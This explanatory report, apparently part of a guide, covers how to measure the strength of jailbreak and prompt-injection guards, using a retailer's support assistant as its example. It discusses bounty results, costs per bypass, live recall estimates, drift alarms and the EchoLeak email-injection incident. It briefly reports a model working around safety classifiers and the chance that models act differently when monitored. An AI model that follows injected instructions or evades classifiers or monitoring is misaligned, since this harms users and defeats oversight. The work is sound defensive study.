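Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. A classifier gives the same email the same score every time and usually gives similar emails similar scores. If the 5% miss rate comes from one type of attack in twenty that always gets through, an attacker who knows only one of the other types will fail 500 times in a row. In such cases, the table is too pessimistic. For example, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 as an unguarded computer-use agent had a single-attempt success rate of 17.8%. If attempts were independent, at least one of 40 would almost certainly succeed, but the success rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6%.

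An attacker who sees which messages the guard blocks can drop the approaches that fail and refine those that nearly work, so the hundredth attempt may be far more dangerous than the first. Once an attack works, the attacker can reuse it or pass it on, and the guard's recall against that attack is close to zero until somebody fixes the gap. The table therefore understates the risk from a skilled and patient attacker, whom the retailer should worry about most.

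Attacking over several turns can also change which model looks safest. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report on closed commercial models, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single-message attacks with multi-turn attacks and found that the models ranked differently on the two tests.

### Measures of effort

Four measures suit an attacker who can try again:

- Time to first bypass is the number of hours or attempts that testers need before one attack succeeds.
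- Cost per bypass is the money an attacker would spend to find one.
- The number of universal bypasses counts the methods that work on many different forbidden requests.
- Answer degradation is how much worse the model's answer is when the user has to get round a guard to obtain it.

Leaving out testers who never succeed underestimates the time needed to get past a guard. Suppose ten testers each attack the retailer's assistant until they succeed or reach 40 hours. Four succeed, after 10, 15, 25 and 30 hours, and six reach the limit. The successful testers took 20 hours on average, but the whole team worked 320 hours for four bypasses, or 80 hours per bypass, which is four times as long. Even this figure is only a rough estimate, because the team is small and four bypasses give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30 to 300 hours per bypass.

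Testers also have to agree on what counts as a bypass. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that in June 2026 a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic later published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The scale scores each jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can find it. The first score depends on the date. A jailbreak that revealed a famous software flaw before anyone else could find it would be serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects that flaw.

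The retailer can use a simpler definition, such as a refund that breaks its policy or an order history sent to the wrong person. It should write the definition down before testing starts, because afterwards the testers and the guard's supplier will both have an interest in how doubtful cases are judged.

A jailbreak can make a model's answers less accurate, which matters most when the attacker wants knowledge. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 and found that its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. However, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable. The retailer can't rely on the loss at all, because a fraudulent refund is worth the same however badly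 the assistant writes the accompanying message.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented test of a guard by human red-teamers is Anthropic's, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The guard was meant to stop people from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer while the main model is still writing it. A language model wrote much of the classifiers' training data from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

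Anthropic ran a bounty programme through HackerOne. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and the researchers estimate that 183 actively took part. Participants had to find a single method that made the guarded model answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a report and paid $95,000 in total. The researchers used usage logs and participants' own estimates to put the effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The often-quoted figure of "over 3,000 hours" comes from this estimate.

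None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. When the researchers required about the same detail as an unguarded model, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Participants therefore got some harmful information past the guard, but none found a universal bypass. Some of the leaked answers probably scored higher than their usefulness warranted, because the most successful participants mainly exploited weaknesses in the automated grading.

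One report did seem to answer everything. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a fault in the software around the guard, which kept sending text to the user briefly after the classifier flagged it. A labelled test set would have missed this fault because the classifier's verdict was correct.

The guard in this test also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude's chat service. At the retailer, that would be about 440,000 requests a day. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, limited to chemical weapons, which raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. In automated tests, it stopped more than 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The bounty hunters never attacked this version, so quoting the 3,000 hours alongside the 0.38 points mixes results from two different systems.

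The researchers also reran a random tenth of the participants' prompts to measure how much protection the classifiers added beyond the model's own safety training. A model without safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, and safety training reduced this only to about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

### A bound from 3,000 hours

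With no universal bypass found in 3,000 hours, the rule of three gives an upper 95% confidence limit on the bypass rate of 3 / 3,000, or one per 1,000 hours. At that upper limit, 50 people each trying for an hour a day would find a bypass every few weeks on average.

It also applies only to testers with the same skill and incentives. The payout was about $20 per estimated hour, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have found stronger attacks with enough incentive. The calculation also counts all hours equally. The active participants spent about 26 hours each on average, so the test provides little evidence of what one person could do in their two-hundredth hour.

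Cunningham and colleagues later tested a new implementation of the same two-classifier design, with thresholds loose enough for practical use. It refused only 0.073% of real traffic. Red-teamers found four bypasses that got the model to answer every target question with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. By their own account, this took an average of 27 hours. The questions, rewards and underlying models had also changed since the earlier test, so the looser thresholds may not be the only reason the bypasses succeeded.

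### The successor

Cunningham and colleagues compared that earlier design with three newer ones. The first uses a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. The second adds a smaller classifier that screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a larger one. The third screens traffic with a detector that reads the main model's activations, and passes on about 5.5%. The researchers counted a bypass as "high-risk" if it answered more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

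| Guard | Red-team queries | High-risk bypasses | Bypasses that answered all eight | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

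Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, for rewards of up to $35,000. The paper does not say how many people took part. The one person who found a high-risk bypass needed 30 hours, so a capable attacker may need no longer than that. For a company estimating how often similar testers will succeed, a better starting point is one bypass in 1,736 hours, or about 0.6 per 1,000 hours. Because this estimate rests on a single success, the true rate could plausibly be nearly three per 1,000 hours.

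The reduction in computation is large and convincing, but the gain in security is less certain. If the final version were no better than the earlier design, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk bypasses on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The researchers also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems. The final version is probably stronger than the earlier design, but these data can't show that it is stronger than the two-classifier sequence.

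The zero for that sequence covers only the bounty programme. According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the programme did find universal bypasses for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### The UK institute's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests the safeguards of leading AI companies with their cooperation. Its experts try to find universal jailbreaks that elicit answers nearly as accurate as those of an unprotected model. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, they had found such jailbreaks for every system they had tested.

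For one model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that gave access to forbidden biological information. For another, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack. The institute describes this as a 40-fold increase and expects that a novice would need far longer. Each figure is for one model and could vary a lot with luck, but luck alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

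This progress was also narrow. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The institute found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097), and it attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. A long time to bypass for weapons questions is therefore very little evidence that a supplier's product will stop malicious emails in a support inbox.

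The institute has also published advice on how to run such evaluations. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles that together form a step-by-step plan. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* works through an example of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The red-team result is one premise of that argument. For the retailer, the other premises would include how many people have a reason to attack the assistant, how much each successful attack would cost, and how soon staff would notice.

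### The price of a bypass

Timm and colleagues at the research non-profit FAR.AI measure a model's resistance to jailbreaks by how much an attacker would have to spend. In July 2026 they built 1,000 jailbreaks by randomly combining known components, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations. They tried these on four leading models and called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The cost is what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend on random search before finding a universal jailbreak. The lower limit for the two strongest models comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

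| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 chosen by an expert | Cost per universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Expertise raised the share of combinations that worked on the two weaker models, from 6% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prices for random search are therefore a poor guide to what a skilled attacker would spend. The counts of successful jailbreaks are also probably too low, because the automated graders missed about 24% of them in a sample that people had checked.

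An attacker using this method would probably spend at least $14,000, if a universal jailbreak exists at all. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which they say can be particularly effective against the strongest targets. They also tested chat rather than agents with tools, and measured each provider's safeguards as a whole, so the prices do not show how much a separate guard contributed.

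### Is a detection rate a security claim?

Some security writers think a guard that catches 99% of attacks has failed. Willison, one of the best-known critics, says in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he is "deeply suspicious" of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because "in web application security 95% is very much a failing grade".

The best argument for this view is that attackers search for the remaining attacks on purpose, so these are not a random sample. Software also lets attackers try again with almost no extra effort. When developers fix a conventional flaw properly, nobody can exploit it, however often they try. A guard with 99% recall leaves the flaw in place and only makes it harder to find. Adaptive testing of the kind discussed in *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) has defeated many published defences whose reported ASR was low.

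A company whose guard has a high detection rate may also take risks it would otherwise avoid. One successful injection through the support inbox could leak data that the retailer can never get back. If managers gave the LLM application access to the whole customer database because of the 99% detection rate, the retailer could be worse off than it would be without the guard.

The way companies sell guards adds to the suspicion. According to Schulhoff's *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, the theory behind these products is that an automated tool finds attacks that work on the customer's model, and the guard then blocks them. A demonstration on those same attacks would show only that the guard stops what the tool found.

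No security measure stops everyone, but a guard can still make attacks more expensive and less frequent. Suppose an expert whose time is worth £50 an hour needs seven hours to get past the retailer's guard. The bypass costs £350, while the assistant can refund at most £50 without a human signature. To make a profit, the attacker has to use the bypass more than seven times before the retailer notices, and many people would look for an easier target.

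The retailer can also treat blocked attempts as warnings. If it suspends an account after three flagged messages, an attacker facing a 5% miss rate has a 14% chance of getting a message through before the suspension, compared with 64% over 20 attempts. Suspension works much less well for email, where a stranger can use another address.

People who argue for guards rarely propose relying on them alone. Anthropic describes its classifiers as one layer among several, along with access controls, safety training and monitoring. In another document, it lists a bug bounty, outside firms that watch forums and black markets for new jailbreaks, and ways to respond quickly when one appears. Similarly, the UK AI Security Institute expects dangerous capabilities to become cheap eventually, but thinks strong safeguards on the leading models can give societies time to prepare.

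The two sides disagree more about how much harm a successful attack does than about the facts. Losses from most refund fraud depend on how many attempts succeed, so a guard that stops 95% of them saves the retailer nearly 95% of the loss, as long as attackers do not adapt. When a customer database leaks, the first successful attack does most of the damage. The critics are right in that case, and the retailer should limit what the assistant can reach before it spends more on detection.

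A guard that takes hours to bypass deters attackers less when they can reuse the bypass. Seven hours of work is a serious obstacle to stealing £50 once, but not if the attacker sells the method to a thousand people. The time the retailer takes to discover and fix a bypass therefore matters as much as the time an attacker takes to find it.

The critics have the better case on the narrower question, because "99% of attacks detected" describes a guard's performance on a particular list of attacks. To make a security claim, a supplier would have to say who attacked the guard, how long they spent, what they knew about it, what counted as success and how many harmless requests it was blocking at the time. Anthropic's two papers include most of this information, so readers can find their weak points.

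## Measurement in live use

Live requests, unlike the inputs in a test set, arrive without labels. The retailer's guard flagged 10,000 of 1,000,000 requests in a day, and staff can read those 10,000 to estimate precision. They can't calculate recall from the flagged requests alone, because it also depends on how many attacks the guard missed among the other 990,000. A sudden drop in flags is hard to interpret too, because attackers may have given up or may have found a way past the guard.

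*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists the shortage of correct labels among the main barriers to monitoring. The report draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants. It quotes Dolin and colleagues, who describe labels for live data as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". It catalogues problems but doesn't give procedures, although practitioners at the workshops repeatedly asked for them. A retailer that wants to do the monitoring in MEASURE 2.4 therefore has to put together its own methods, mostly from ordinary statistics.

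### Running the guard without blocking

Before the guard blocks any requests, the retailer can run it in shadow mode for a few weeks. The guard scores each request and the software stores the score, but the main model answers as usual.

For each flagged request, a silent run also records the assistant's answer and any refund that followed, which are missing once the guard starts to block. If staff find 45 attacks in a sample of flagged requests and the main model refused 40 of them, blocking would have prevented only five successful attacks in that sample. The retailer can also use the stored scores to test other thresholds without running the guard again.

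The drawback of shadow mode is that every attack reaches the model. It is therefore safest to test a new guard this way while an old one continues to block, although the retailer then sees outcomes only for the requests the old guard allowed. Attackers also have no reason to change their messages while nobody is blocking them, so the new guard's recall will probably fall once it starts to block.

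### Estimating what the guard missed

To estimate recall, staff draw random samples from the flagged and unflagged requests separately, then label each request without seeing the guard's verdict. Separate samples are necessary because 2,500 requests drawn from all traffic would include only about 25 flagged ones.

Suppose staff label 500 of the 10,000 flagged requests and find 45 attacks. That is 9%, so the guard caught about 900 attacks that day. They also label 2,000 of the 990,000 unflagged requests and find one attack, which implies about 495 missed attacks. Estimated recall is 900 / (900 + 495), or 65%.

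The estimate of 495 missed attacks is based on a single message. The 95% confidence interval for one attack in 2,000 requests runs from about 0.0013% to 0.28%, or from 13 to 2,755 missed attacks, so recall could be anywhere from about 25% to 99%. Even if the sample had contained no attacks, by the rule of three the guard could still have missed as many as 1,485, which would put its recall at 38%.

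Labelling more requests narrows the interval slowly. If staff labelled 50,000 unflagged requests and found 25 attacks, the interval would be about 55% to 74%, but at a minute per request the work would take 833 hours. If they spread it over 25 days, the result would be an average over a period in which both the guard and the attacks may have changed.

A slower and stronger judge can be used to select unflagged requests for staff to review. Suppose the retailer runs a judge on 99,000 requests, a random tenth of the day's unflagged traffic, and the judge marks 1,000 as suspicious. Staff label all 1,000 and find 45 attacks, which corresponds to 450 in the full day's unflagged traffic. If the judge catches 90% of the attacks that the guard misses, the true number of missed attacks is about 500.

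| Unflagged requests that staff label | Attacks found | Estimated recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random | 1 | 65% | 25% to 99% |
| 50,000 at random | 25 | 65% | 55% to 74% |
| 1,000 that the judge marked | 45 | 64% | 57% to 71% |

These intervals treat the figure of 900 caught attacks as exact. Allowing for its uncertainty would widen the last two intervals by a couple of points at each end.

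The method in the last row is cheap and precise, but it assumes that the judge catches 90% of the attacks that the guard misses. If the judge caught only half of them, the guard would have missed 900 attacks and its recall would be 50%. If the judge caught a fifth, recall would be 29%. The retailer can test the judge on known attacks that got past the guard, but both may overlook the same new kind of attack. Labelling some of the requests that the judge cleared would help to check for this, although a small sample has the same weakness as the original 2,000. Workshop participants quoted by Rao and colleagues also asked how human labelling and model judges should work together, but their report does not answer the question.

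Staff can also check the requests where a missed attack would do the most damage. Suppose 40,000 of the unflagged requests ended in a refund, a new delivery address or an email to an outsider. If staff label 2,000 of these and find four attacks, the guard missed about 80 attacks among the 40,000, with an interval from roughly 22 to 205. This estimate leaves out attacks that the model ignored and attacks that merely produced a wrong answer, so it doesn't give overall recall, but it may be more useful to a retailer worried about fraud.

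Labelling mistakes matter more than usual because attacks are so rare. If labellers wrongly call one harmless request in 1,000 an attack, they will mislabel about two requests in a sample of 2,000, which adds about 990 to the estimate of missed attacks. A second person should therefore check every supposed attack in the unflagged sample, which takes little time because there are so few. The retailer can measure the opposite mistake by adding some known attacks to the sample without telling the labellers and counting how many they overlook.

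The retailer can also estimate the base rate from the same samples. The 900 caught and 495 missed attacks make up about one request in 700, which it can use in place of the one in 1,000 it had assumed. The interval is wide here too, from about one in 1,100 to one in 270.

### Planted attacks and appeals

Random samples take too long to reveal a sudden fault. The retailer's staff can check more quickly by sending known attacks through the live chat window and the support inbox, using test accounts that no money can leave.

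Suppose the retailer sends 100 planted attacks a day and the guard normally catches 90. If its recall on these attacks hasn't changed, it will catch fewer than 82 on only about one day in 200. If recall drops to 75%, it will catch fewer than 82 on more than nine days in ten, so the retailer would usually notice within a day. Planted attacks also test the software around the guard. If an update stops the body of forwarded emails from reaching the classifier, a planted email will reveal the fault, which a test on stored data would miss.

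The resulting recall applies only to the planted attacks. Staff should vary the senders and the wording, or the guard may learn to recognise the test account. They also have to exclude these messages from the random samples, since 100 extra attacks a day would noticeably inflate the estimated base rate.

Appeals, which MEASURE 3.3 covers, help the retailer assess false positives but not missed attacks, because nobody appeals when an attack succeeds. In the example, 9,100 of the 10,000 flagged requests were harmless. If 182 customers appealed, that would be 2% of the people wrongly blocked. Knowing this share helps the retailer interpret the daily number of appeals. A jump to 400 with no increase in flags suggests that the guard has begun to block a different group of customers, perhaps with stronger reasons to complain.

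However, the 2% may vary between groups, for example if the appeal page is only in English. Rao and colleagues report a workshop participant's warning that most people ignore automated requests for feedback and that those who respond tend to be unhappy. Attackers can also appeal, so staff should read a blocked request before counting the appeal as evidence of a false positive.

### Alarms for drift

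Drift is a gradual or sudden change in the requests or in the guard's scores. The retailer can detect it without labels by comparing today's traffic with traffic from a reference period. It can compare, for example, the share of requests flagged, the spread of scores, the length and language of messages, and how often the assistant uses each tool.

It is difficult to decide how large a change should raise an alarm. If the guard flags 10,000 requests on a typical day, chance alone would move the count by about 100 either way. By a standard statistical test, 10,300 flags would therefore be strong evidence of change, but a sale or a late delivery van could easily cause that increase. The retailer would do better to base its limits on how much the count varied on the same weekday in previous weeks.

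The overall spread of scores can hide a change that matters. One common measure, the population stability index, sorts scores into bands and adds up the following quantity for each band:

(today's share − reference share) × ln(today's share / reference share)

Suppose 95% of requests normally score below 0.1, 4% score between 0.1 and the threshold, and 1% score above the threshold. Today the shares are 92.2%, 6.8% and 1%. The population stability index is about 0.016, and by a rule of thumb from credit scoring, an index below 0.1 counts as stable. But 28,000 more requests than usual scored in the middle band. They might be harmless emails about a new product, or attacks that someone has reworded until they pass. The retailer needs a separate alarm for that band, and staff should label a sample from it the same day.

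Scores can also change because the guard has changed, for example if the supplier updates it without notice. To tell the causes apart, the retailer can rescore a fixed set of old requests every day. Those scores move only if the guard has changed, so a shift in the live scores alone means the traffic has changed.

Drift alarms can miss a large increase in undetected attacks. If missed attacks doubled from 495 to 990, the number of flagged requests would stay the same and the unflagged traffic would change by one part in 2,000, which is too little to set off an alarm with a reasonable threshold.

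Practitioners have not settled how to use these alarms. According to Rao and colleagues, participants in NIST's workshops asked for agreed "deviation thresholds", the points at which a change should trigger a review. One said it was unclear what an organisation should do after detecting an anomaly. Another asked how monitoring for drift works when the operator keeps intervening. The retailer would face that problem as soon as it lowered its flagging threshold in response to an alarm, because the flag rate would rise for a reason unrelated to the traffic. It would have to start a new reference period after each change.

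### What operators disclose

Rates from live traffic are much scarcer than test scores. The figures from OpenAI, GuardionAI and Alice described earlier all come from labelled test sets. Anthropic has published several rates from production, including the refusal rates of 0.05% and 0.073% for its Constitutional Classifiers. Its filters look for misuse such as help with cyberattacks, so the rates don't show how often an injection guard would interrupt a retailer's customers, but they are useful examples of such disclosures.

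When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said classifiers would look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, along with attempts to copy the model's abilities. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer flagged requests instead. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

That figure counts sessions and includes both correct flags and false positives. If a typical session had 20 requests and a flagged session had only one flagged request, flagging 5% of sessions would mean flagging 0.25% of requests. The rate also depends heavily on what people ask. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that, on a set of agent tasks called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5's pass rate was 22.8% on tasks it answered itself, 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. Those rates imply that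 the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks, about three times the 5% rate for ordinary sessions.

The 5% figure also went out of date quickly. Fable 5 was withdrawn within days and returned on 1 July with a new classifier that might cause false positives, according to *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026). Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. In August it retrained the biology classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In September, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reported that some users could also see roughly 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity.

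These reductions help users, but they don't show whether the filters improved. Suppose the retailer cut its daily flags by 85%, from 10,000 to 1,500. If a better guard still caught all 900 attacks, precision would rise from 9% to 60%. If the retailer instead raised the threshold and missed half of those attacks, precision would still rise to 30%, and the retailer could report the same 85% reduction. Anthropic says it rewrote the classifier's rules in detail and verified that the new version would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. Recall figures from before and after the change would have shown whether the new version caught as much of that content as the old one.

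Anthropic also planned some safeguards, hidden from users, to limit the use of Fable 5 in developing competing models. Willison (2026) quoted the company's estimate that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Users who aren't told that their answers have been deliberately weakened have no reason to appeal, so the operator loses one of its few sources of information about false positives. After criticism, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make these safeguards visible.

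Anthropic says on its current help page for two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, that it expects no such intervention on most requests. Any intervention rate below 50% would meet that expectation.

Inadequate filters can delay a product's release. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him describing the classifiers as "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The quoted passage doesn't specify the standard or which measurement fell short of it, so outside readers can't compare Anthropic's standard or its classifiers' results with another company's.

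### Incidents

In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs described a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with employees' emails and documents. An outsider could send an email that made Copilot leak a company's internal data without any employee clicking on anything. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), an analysis named after the flaw, Copilot's defences already included a prompt-injection classifier, an output filter and browser restrictions.

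Most of the methods described above would probably have missed such an attack. A random sample of 2,000 from 990,000 unflagged requests has a 0.2% chance of including any particular email. One email doesn't shift the spread of scores, and an employee who notices nothing won't complain. A judge might have caught it if the operator had sent it that email. Planted attacks would have revealed the weakness only if a tester had already thought of something similar. For rare attacks with severe consequences, an operator depends largely on red-teamers and outside researchers to find the weakness before attackers do.

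EchoLeak also showed that defences can fail together, so three layers that each miss 10% of attacks may let through far more than the one in 1,000 expected if they failed independently.

A single incident can't show how common such bypasses are, but it can improve later measurements. The retailer can add the attack and variations on it to its planted tests. It can also search its stored requests for earlier uses of the same method.

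Published incident rates need similar care. Anthropic reported that internal monitoring caught its model Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or showing other unwanted behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. At the retailer's volume, that would be fewer than 100 cases a day. The rate includes only what the monitoring caught, so it is a lower bound on how often the behaviour occurred. The model may also behave differently when it detects monitoring. Rao and colleagues identify detecting such deceptive behaviour as the only barrier specific to security monitoring.

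### Keeping the evidence

The measurements above depend on records that many systems don't keep. A team can't estimate recall from a log that contains only flagged requests. Rao and colleagues also list fragmented logs as a barrier. The retailer might store the guard's score in one system, the assistant's answer in another and the refund in a third. Unless all three record the same request number, nobody can tell whether an unflagged email led to a payment.

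For each request, flagged or not, the retailer needs to keep:

- the text that the guard received, which may differ from the text that the main model received
- the score, the threshold and the version of the guard
- the verdict of any other filter
- the answer, the tool calls and their results

Keeping more text increases the privacy risk, but if the retailer deleted logs after four weeks, staff could not investigate a theft that a customer reported in the fifth. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of business customers' traffic, partly to find attacks spread over many requests and partly to identify false positives. It said it would log all human access to the data and delete almost all the data after 30 days. The retailer could keep full text for a similar period, and scores and outcomes for longer.

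Organisations also need to agree on what to count. At a May 2026 workshop on AI incident management, NIST announced two planned lines of work in its slides, *AI Incident Management*. One would update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI, and the other would cover harm from misuse and malfunctions. An injection that leaks a customer's order history could belong to both. Another presentation, on the proposed standard ISO/IEC 25870, covered what data an incident report should contain. Its slides, which NIST published, compare existing schemes for reporting software flaws, faulty medical devices and unsafe consumer products.

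In slides for the same workshop, Sean McGregor proposed that when a company hosts a model and the model serves a request it isn't supposed to, that counts as a security incident. If the guard misses 495 attacks a day and the assistant carries out a tenth of them, the retailer has about 50 incidents a day under this rule. If it counted only attacks that cost more than £50, it might have two or three. An operator could therefore report far fewer incidents by switching definitions, without changing its guard, so a published incident count needs to include the definition used.
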